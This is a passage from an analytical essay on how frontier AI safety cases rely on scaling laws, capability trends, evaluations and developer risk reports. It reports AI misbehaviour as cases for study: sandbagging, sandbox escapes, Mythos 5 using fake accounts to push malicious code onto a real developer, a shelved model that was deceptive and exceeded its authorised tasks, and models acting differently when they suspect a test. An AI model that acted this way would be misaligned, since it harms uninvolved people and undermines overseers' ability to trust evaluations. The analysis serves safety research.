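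The gap does not show that METR's measurements are wrong, because real work is messier than METR's tasks and METR has long said that models do worse on messy tasks. Naam's figures are less reassuring in a safety case than they would be to someone worried about how soon AI will replace researchers, because some dangerous tasks are closer to METR's tidy tasks than to office work. Breaking into a computer is one example, since an attacker can usually tell at once whether it has worked.

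### AI that speeds up AI research

A trend over time can also change when its causes change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one such cause, the use of AI to do AI research. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

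Extrapolations are very sensitive to changes of pace. If a horizon of 27 hours doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 270 hours in a year. If it doubles every 1.8 months, it reaches about 2,700 hours.

Some experts had expected a much smaller change, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that one model was an unusually big step and the pace was otherwise steady. That explanation does not hold once unreleased models are included. A trend fitted to public data therefore covers only the models that companies have chosen to release, and leaves out those that could first cause trouble inside a company.

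The evidence is hard for anyone else to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it was not allowed to discuss. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A separate METR review found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's judgement deserves weight because it saw the data and was willing to contradict the company, but an assessor who relies on it has to trust METR without being able to follow the argument from evidence to conclusion.

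### The proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only with adequate safeguards in place. Their suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, which is another way of writing loss:

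perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code kept out of training, before reinforcement learning begins. The fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Since lower perplexity is better, a limit would be a minimum. A company would not train a model below that minimum until its methods for monitoring AI had reached an agreed milestone.

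Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It is a single number that falls smoothly, and companies can forecast it before a large training run. It reflects both better methods and bigger computers, so a company could not get around a perplexity limit just by training more efficiently, as it could with a limit on computing power. Cotra called it a natural measure to track.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In his strongest example, given in the Rupture Brief, GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first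 reasoning model, have almost the same loss, about 0.904. On Anthropic's internal capability index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, and the whole difference came from training that loss does not measure.

OpenAI's models show the same pattern on a larger scale. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4 to more than two hours for GPT-5. A 2023 limit prohibiting models with a loss even slightly lower than GPT-4's would have stopped GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model, but allowed nearly all of OpenAI's other progress until late 2025.

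Comparing companies is harder still, because each measures loss on its own private code and splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a piece of code equally well, each with a total loss of 27 nats. If one splits the code into 30 tokens and the other into 25, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.08, and the second model looks much worse. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Deliberate gaming is harder to correct. A company close to the limit could leave some code out of the training data to raise its measured loss, then restore the lost skill with reinforcement learning. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay had proposed.

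Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his objection about reinforcement learning rests on OpenAI's models and is convincing. Perplexity is still useful because an unexpectedly large fall in loss would be a good reason to stop and test a model, though a small fall would not justify skipping the tests.

### Hooke's law and the railway axle

Simon and colleagues list scaling laws beside simple physical laws discovered by measurement, such as Boyle's law for gases, Ohm's law for electric currents and Hooke's law for springs. Engineers relied on some of these long before anyone could explain them. Robert Hooke published the rule that a spring's stretch is proportional to the force on it in 1678, but physicists couldn't calculate the forces between atoms until quantum mechanics was developed in the 1920s. Atoms in a solid rest where their energy is lowest, and the force pulling them back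 when they are displaced is the slope of the energy curve. Near the lowest point of a smooth curve, the slope grows in proportion to the distance from that point, so the force is proportional to the stretch as long as the stretch is small.

Engineers had used Hooke's law for some 250 years by then, and it served them well partly because they knew where it stopped holding. A one-metre bar of ordinary structural steel stretches by 1 mm under a stress of 200 newtons per square millimetre. At about 250 newtons per square millimetre, it starts to stretch much more and no longer returns to its original length. It breaks only after stretching by about 200 mm. Anyone can find these limits by pulling a few bars apart, and an overloaded steel beam usually sags before it falls.

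Cast iron gives much less warning. In 1847 a cast-iron girder of Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the Dee at Chester snapped under a train, and five people died. Railway axles gave even less warning, breaking after years of service under loads far below what they could carry in a single test. From the 1850s August Wöhler, a German railway engineer, turned test axles under load millions of times and showed that the repeated loading caused the breaks. An axle obeys Hooke's law very closely on almost every turn until a crack has grown through it, so the railways could not use the law, which predicts how far metal stretches, to predict when an axle would break.

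Language models could fail in the same way. A model's loss could match the scaling law's prediction exactly even as the model acquired a dangerous skill or began to behave differently when it detected signs of a test.

These regularities also describe different kinds of things. Hooke's law describes a material, and a scaling law describes something fairly similar, a particular way of training networks on a particular sort of data. The doubling of time horizons describes an industry, with its budgets, staff and choice of methods. It resembles Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore proposed a doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed it to every two years. Chipmakers kept to the trend partly by planning around it. Such a trend can continue for decades, but only while people keep doing what produces it.

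### When to rely on an unexplained regularity

These cases suggest five tests for a safety case that uses a regularity nobody can explain.

An empirical regularity can support a safety case only if it is about the same thing as the case's claim. Wöhler's axles illustrate the risk of a mismatch, and loss has the same weakness. The time horizon is closer to what people worry about, but a safety claim about weapons needs results from tasks that resemble making weapons.

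To support a safety claim with a measured regularity, we have to know the range in which the regularity holds and keep the claim inside it. Simon and colleagues want their theory to be explicit about where it breaks down, as theories in physics are. A measured regularity can meet that standard too, if someone has tested it until it failed. METR did this when it declared its old tasks unreliable above 16 hours.

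A trend used to support a safety claim should also hold when training methods change. Steelmakers can recognize a new alloy and know that it needs new tests. But AI developers change their methods with almost every model, and reasoning models broke the link between loss and capability even though the scaling law for loss still held.

For a trend to support a safety claim, nobody should be aiming at the measure. Unlike steel, companies often change their behavior when they are tested. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon, and a company could buy training data for similar tasks. The essay noted that companies were already concentrating on those skills for commercial reasons, though it did not accuse anyone of gaming the measure on purpose.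 Companies want high scores on tests that advertise their models, but they would want low scores if a legal or voluntary limit meant that a high score could stop them.

Finally, a regularity can support a safety claim only if people can detect its failure before it causes harm. Engineers can see that a bar has stayed stretched after the load is removed, and so know of the problem before the bar breaks. If a forecast of loss is wrong, the developer finds out during training, when nobody is using the model. But if a model has a dangerous skill that was forecast from the trend to be a year away, the developer might not find out until someone uses that skill.

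| Test | Hooke's law for a steel beam | Scaling law, to forecast loss | Time horizon, to show a model lacks an ability | Perplexity, as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the thing claimed | Yes, for stretching | Yes | Partly | Only before reinforcement learning |
| Range known | Yes | Fairly well | Only for checkable tasks | No |
| Survives changes in training | New alloys need new tests | Needs refitting | The pace has changed | Reasoning models broke the link |
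| Not a target | Yes | Mostly | No | It would become one |
| Failure shows before harm | Usually | Yes | Not reliably | Not reliably |

A scaling law best supports claims about loss, but no regulator needs to know a model's loss for its own sake. A developer can still use the law to plan, for example to decide how much testing to prepare before a large training run.

A developer can use the time horizon in a similar way if it leaves a margin, like the factor of safety for a boiler. Suppose experts judged a model dangerous once it could complete 100-hour tasks of some kind half the time, and the developer measured the horizon on such tasks every three months. The measurement could be too low by a factor of 2.3, as in ErnestScribbler's analysis. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would also grow by a factor of 1.8 between measurements. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about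 4, so the developer would have to act once the measured horizon passed about 24 hours. If the pace of progress doubled, the combined factor would be more than 7, and the developer would have to act at about 14 hours.

The threshold in this example is invented. Setting a real one requires knowing how the harm would come about, which can't be learned from a trend. The margin also covers only the errors that someone has thought to measure. If progress is slower than the developer assumed, some of the caution will have been unnecessary, but if it is faster than even the margin allows, the developer will find out at the next measurement. Whether three months is soon enough depends on what the model can do in the meantime.

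## What do safety arguments for frontier models rest on in practice?

Test results and trends become a safety argument only when someone connects them to a claim about harm. Researchers began proposing ways to do this for frontier models in 2024, and developers have since published such arguments.

### Unable, prevented or unwilling

Suppose a criminal asks a language model for help breaking into a power company's network. The developer could argue that the model is not good enough at hacking to help, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model would decline even if nothing stopped it. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls these arguments inability, control and trustworthiness. It adds a fourth, deference, for a future in which people rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers much more powerful than today's.

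Inability is the simplest of these arguments, because it depends only on the most a model can do and not on how it tends to behave. The argument no longer holds once a model can do the harm, and the developer then has to make a different one.

A safeguards argument may rely on training the model to refuse, on classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), or on limits on who can use the model. It has to hold against people who look for gaps. Researchers have also studied how a developer could safely use a model it does not trust by containing and monitoring it. A trustworthiness argument depends most on generalisation, since the model has to behave well in situations no tester thought to create.

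In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketched an inability case for a general-purpose model in wide use. The case lists dangerous capabilities as "red lines" and gives evidence that the model does not cross them. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for the next few models.

### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out one branch of an inability case in detail. The case's main claim is that releasing a model would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Developers who test for dangerous capabilities already make this argument implicitly, and Goemans and colleagues set out its steps so that people could disagree with particular ones.

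The main claim is that the model would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks and poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the second part of the claim depends on the developer watching for new kinds of attack after release, revising the safety case if one appears, and being able to take the model offline quickly.

The claim about conventional attacks divides into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The model must not raise that person's ability to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer has to test at least the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model which cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

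Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. These exercises are useful only if they predict real hacking ability and the pass mark matches the skill of real attackers. Testers can check the pass mark by giving the same exercises to people. Goemans and colleagues also claim that nothing else about the exercises matters.

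The tree rests on a test in which the model scored no higher than an apprentice. This result is evidence of the model's limits only if the testers got it to perform as well as it could, which is called elicitation. They might have tried too little, for example by not giving the model suitable tools or extra training on worked solutions. The model might also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The last claim in the tree is that the testers could not have underestimated the model in any other way.

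Goemans and colleagues do not classify the steps by the kind of support they have, but one can do so:

| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Every cyberattack is either conventional or new | True by definition |
| The developer would stop a new kind of attack in time | Bare assumption, though the developer can rehearse |
| The chosen scenarios include the easiest attacks | Empirical regularity, from experts' knowledge of past attacks |
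| A model that fails at easy attacks fails at hard ones | Empirical regularity |
| A model that fails the exercises would fail against real infrastructure | Empirical regularity |
| The pass mark matches an apprentice's skill | Statistical inference from a sample of people |
| Nothing else about the exercises matters | Bare assumption |
| The test covers the ways attackers would use the model | Empirical regularity, from experts' knowledge of past use |
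| The model scored below the pass mark | Observation |
| It would do so on other exercises of the same kind | Statistical inference |
| The testers tried hard enough | Empirical regularity |
| The model was not sandbagging | Empirical regularity |
| There is no other way to underestimate the model | Bare assumption |

The observation and the statistical inferences do not depend on a theory of how the model works. Suppose the model solves 10 of 50 exercises, or 20 per cent, and apprentices solve 35 per cent. If the 50 are a random sample of such exercises, the model's true success rate is probably between about 9 and 31 per cent, which is below the apprentices' rate. If the model solved 20 per cent of only 20 exercises, the range would be roughly 2 to 38 per cent. That range includes the apprentices' rate, so the test would not show whether the model does worse than they do.

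Safety arguments are less secure when they assume that a model that fails at an easy attack will also fail at harder ones. This is usually true of people, but *Humanity's First Exam* reports that models that do very well on difficult tests still make mistakes on questions that are easy for people. The attacks that are easy for a model may therefore differ from those that are easy for a person, and a developer who tests only the attacks that are easiest for people could miss one that is easy for the model.

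The step about sandbagging relies on a scaling trend. Goemans and colleagues argue that extra training on worked solutions should bring out a hidden ability, and that a model could resist this only after a sudden jump in its abilities. A smooth trend in the loss or test scores of earlier models in the same family is some evidence against such a jump. But OpenAI's first reasoning model was much more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the improvement.

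Goemans and colleagues explicitly leave three steps in their template as assumptions without evidence. The first, that every attack is either conventional or new, is harmless because "new" means "not conventional". The other two are that the list of possible flaws is complete, one for the exercises and one for the elicitation. Bloomfield and Rushby wanted every argument from testing to state a claim of this kind and support it, but the template only states the claims. Goemans and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about completeness may be the core challenge for frontier safety cases.

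### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how much confidence an argument like this deserves. They expanded the part about new kinds of attack, using invented details. The developer claims that it would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It also claims that the damage in those seven days would stay below $1 billion, because no new kind of attack has ever done that much damage in the week after its detection. This second claim rests on a simple empirical regularity from a time when attackers did not have the model.

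For the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues counted seven parts that someone has to assign a probability. Three are the strength of the evidence for each stage of the response, three are claims that this evidence is representative, and one is that the stages follow one another without delay. If the parts are independent,

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

A more cautious method adds up the doubts:

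confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the cautious method does not need it. The chance that at least one part fails is at most the sum of each part's chance of failing, however the failures are related.

Multiplication gave a confidence of about 0.2, using illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence and some doubt about the other four parts. The cautious method gave a number below zero, so it guaranteed no confidence at all. To reach 95 per cent confidence by either method, each of the seven parts needs about 99.3 per cent, because their doubts can add up to only about 5 percentage points. In a case with 70 parts, each would need about 99.93 per cent.

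Assigning those probabilities requires judgement. For example, part of the seven-day claim is that the company would take its model offline within a day of learning that the safety claim had become false. The evidence is a successful rehearsal of the emergency procedure. But a rehearsal costs the company little, while a real shutdown could cost it a great deal. Anyone who assigns a probability is therefore forecasting what executives will do under pressure, and no measurement of the model can help with that forecast.

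To make such forecasts more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini the roles of experts such as economists and policy analysts, and asked each for a probability. Each copy then received a summary of the panel's answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. On 100 already resolved questions from a forecasting website, the panel's probabilities matched the actual frequency of events more closely than the website's did.

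The panel then judged eight objections that Goemans and colleagues had raised against their own template. It gave seven of them a 62 to 73 per cent chance of being correct, including the objection that testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on. It gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that a scheming model could evade the extra training meant to expose it. Repeated runs produced similar figures, but this is weak evidence that the figures are right, because copies of one model share its blind spots. These judgements also can't be checked against known answers, as the panel's answers to the forecasting questions could.

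Assessors also use judgement to decide which parts go into the calculation and how much confidence is enough. The method lets them adjust a result by hand if they think the formula is misleading. Barrett and colleagues concluded that numerical confidence is hard to justify, although trying to calculate it can improve a case by exposing its weakest steps.

A safety case could be stronger if it used independent arguments for the same claim. If two such arguments each give 80 per cent confidence in the claim, both fail only 4 per cent of the time. But it is hard to find arguments that do not share a weakness, such as reliance on the same tests.

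### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest safety arguments that any developer has published. Anthropic does not title them safety cases, but they make claims about risk and support them with evidence. METR, the non-profit that made the time-horizon measurements, has reviewed several. Outside reviewers are valuable because a company that wants to release a model also wants its argument to succeed. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

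In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the claim more exactly, as one about autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic extended its conclusion to future models within a stated scope. It could not test models that did not yet exist, so it relied on similar models behaving similarly.

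Anthropic's February 2026 report also covered the risk that its models might automate AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Some of the evidence came from a survey, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR reached the same verdict after taking into account the changes Anthropic planned to make to the report.

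Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to a safety case. Its argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, has eight numbered claims. Among other things, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment would do little expected harm, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage. The report therefore combines arguments from inability, trustworthiness and safeguards.

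Four points support the claim about unknown misalignment. Earlier Anthropic models do not seem to have had such misalignment. Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. Anthropic also thinks its own training is somewhat unlikely to have produced it, and its tests of the finished models did not reveal it.

The first two supports are regularities, one about successive models and the other about deliberately bad training. The tests of the finished models are observations, but Anthropic needs a regularity to infer from them how the models will behave in use. The four supports together are also weaker than they look if they share a flaw. Anthropic presumably judged its earlier models by similar tests, so a fault in the tests would undermine the record of those models too.

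Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It lists among the limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. One of the eight claims is that its list of threats is sufficient, the kind of completeness claim that the cyber template leaves unsupported. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model's reasoning can be useful to check, but its reassurance is weak evidence that the model can be trusted.

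According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top scores on its best task-based tests. A test that every new model passes can no longer support the argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability.

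The report also disclosed a safeguards failure unrelated to theory. For eleven months, the classifiers for catching requests about biological weapons were switched off for exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026), in the news article *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the number of exchanges at 133 million. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote its February report, and it later revised that report's verdict for the worse. A safeguards argument therefore needs evidence that a classifier is switched on, as well as evidence that it performs well in tests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for revealing mistakes that it did not have to disclose, and says he would have expected some at least as bad.

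### What METR could check

METR's access for the August report varied by subject. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and it called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find a bad step in its argument, but they have to take the evidence on trust.

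METR saw much more non-public data when it reviewed the section on automated research, and it found a problem that an outsider could not have found. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI assistance. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

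METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to 2. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

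The disagreement was over a regularity, the pace of improvement, and over how to report a measurement so close to a limit. An estimate of 1.97 cannot show that the true value is below 2 unless its margin of error is tiny. A boiler inspector would have the same problem if rough measurements gave a factor of safety of 5.03 and the rules required 5. The inspector would measure again or lower the pressure. A claim that the acceleration was below 3 would have had much better support, but the threshold in Anthropic's policy is 2.

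### A release and a cancelled release

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Testers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

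The fall from 39 per cent is large enough to be convincing for scenarios of this kind. The difference between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent probably means nothing, since chance could easily produce it even with 1,000 scenarios. But these rates come from a weakened sandbox, and to apply them to real use, Anthropic has to assume that a model which stays inside a weak sandbox will also respect limits elsewhere. Anthropic says that real behaviour is harder to predict because Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

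In August Anthropic had also rated misalignment risk as low for a group of models that included Mythos 5, so the rating stayed the same while the rate of leaving the sandbox fell about twelvefold. This could be reasonable, because "low" may cover a wide range and the argument also depends on monitoring and on limits to the models' abilities. But it suggests that the sandbox result contributed rather little to the rating. In a safety case, the company would have to state how high the rate could go before the conclusion changed.

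Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The public learned that the model had failed to meet a company standard, but did not learn of a safety case.

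Deciding to withhold a model requires much less theory than deciding to release one. If a model deceives testers, OpenAI need only assume that a model that deceives in tests will sometimes deceive in use. A model that passes the same tests might still deceive in circumstances the testers did not create. OpenAI's decision to withhold a model is good evidence that its tests can stop a release, which matters for any company that cites its tests as a safeguard.

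OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it passed the tests, the strength of that evidence would depend on how the company fixed the problem. Suppose a set of tests wrongly passes one unsafe model in ten. If a developer keeps adjusting a model and tests five versions, all of them unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent, assuming the results are independent. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions failed before one passed, and whether the developer withheld some tests from the people making the adjustments.

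### Test results or design decisions?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan raise a more basic objection to frontier safety cases, which is that developers argue a model is safe to release because they could not find anything wrong with it. Aircraft makers also test their engines, for example by firing birds into them, but they argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, not because it did not crash in tests.

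Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to run from the start of development until the developer retires the model. The developer would list the ways the model could cause harm, remove or reduce each one, and record who accepted the remaining risk. For weapons knowledge, the record might begin with the choice of texts for the training data, then cover the training that teaches the model to refuse and further measures for requests that still get through. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for moving directly from evidence to the claim about new kinds of attack, without an argument connecting the two.

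They add that people proposing safety cases for AI justify them by their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If AI safety cases leave out the methods those industries use, the industries' record no longer supports them. This is a good point, although Sujan and colleagues found that even the original record doesn't prove that safety cases work.

The best reply to Feakins and colleagues comes from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), although it was not written in response to them. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, so they know before they build it what each part should do, whereas AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. Lee and colleagues conclude that assurance for AI has to be driven by discovery and continually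 updated. On this view, developers rely on tests because testing is how they learn what a model can do.

The reply explains why safety arguments rely so heavily on tests, but it does not justify leaving out development. A record of decisions and checks throughout development might have revealed the missing bioweapon classifiers, which no test of the model could have done. Anthropic's August report partly meets the critics' demand, because part of its argument concerns the training process. But Anthropic says only that this training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unknown misalignment, a weaker conclusion than the one it draws from testing the finished models.

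An example that Feakins and colleagues give of reducing a risk by design has the same difficulty. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Choosing that method is a design decision, but the evidence that it works comes from testing. An engineer can calculate how much a thicker wall will reduce the stress in a boiler before building it. A developer who removes texts about weapons from the training data can reasonably expect a less dangerous model, but has to test the model to find out how much less dangerous it is.

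## At which steps does missing theory block the argument?

A safety case for a frontier model has to support conclusions about situations nobody has tested. Most of those conclusions depend on five inferences. Each inference would be sound if a particular general law held, but nobody has established any of these laws, so developers rely on something weaker.

| Inference | Premise | Law that would justify it | What developers use instead |
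|---|---|---|---|
| From tests to use | The model behaved well in tests | A model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test | Realistic tests, and checks on how often the model suspects one |
| From behaviour to motive | The model does what its training rewarded | A given course of training produces a known motive | Tests in unfamiliar situations |
| From failed elicitation to inability | Testers could not get the model to do something dangerous | A limit on how much better methods could draw out | Hard trying, sometimes with a margin |
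| From one model to its successor | This model behaved well | A limit on how far behaviour moves when training changes | The record of earlier models |
| From several safeguards to a joint failure rate | Each safeguard seldom fails | The safeguards fail independently, or together at a known rate | Multiplication, or safeguards of different kinds |

### From tests to use

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognise or suspect that it is being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for it in unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it will break a rule to finish a task. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a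 Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Considering the possibility of a test is weaker than believing in it, and the 96 per cent comes from one test. But at that rate, few results come from a model with no suspicion. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests of this kind and the model behaves well in all of them. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate in such tests is probably below 0.3 per cent. But if suspicion affects behaviour, only the 40 tests in which the model never mentioned being tested are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 clean tests only show that its failure rate is probably below 7.5 per cent. Some of those 40 may not count either, because a model can suspect a test without writing so.

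Models are also fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked to. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real users, and had 12 models judge which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

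Making tests more realistic may not stop models from suspecting the tests that matter most. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not do yet, so the task itself gives a model good reason to suspect a test. Williams and colleagues largely avoid this problem by replaying real conversations. Models suspected a test in these replays about as rarely as they do in actual use, but ordinary ChatGPT conversations seldom offer a chance to sabotage anything important.

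Whether suspicion changes behaviour is a separate question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to put a marker in its output during tests. The marker almost disappeared when the model was told that the scenario was not an evaluation. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a model in deployment can still be under test. This shows that suspicion can control behaviour, but not how often the link arises by accident, because the researchers built it in deliberately.

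Other teams have looked for the link in ordinary models by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal values to strengthen or weaken an idea. Several found that weakening the idea that it is being tested also changed a model's safety-related behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) raises the good objection that the numbers that represent "this is a test" may overlap with those that represent "refuse this request". Steering would then change both, even if the model's suspicion had no effect on its refusals. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that a model's ability to spot a test and its tendency to act on that knowledge can be partly independent.

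Anthropic examined the internal signals of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of which way this awareness changed those choices, or by how much.

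We cannot assume that suspicion always improves behaviour. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer unconnected to the exercise to approve malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

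Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. If it believed this, awareness of a test made it behave worse. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so the reasoning may have been closer to an excuse than a belief.

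Newer models behaved better in this exercise. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but might not if the models were aware of the test. Both explanations fit the results, and there is no theory of evaluation awareness to decide between them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it suspected a test.

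### From good behaviour to the motive behind it

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader decides which of a model's outputs earn a reward. A model that behaves honestly after this training may have learned to do what its developer intends, or it may have learned to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards honesty. (A motive here is whatever the model's behaviour depends on, and does not require feelings.) On the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, a record of honest behaviour that is equally probable under both motives has zero weight, however long it is.

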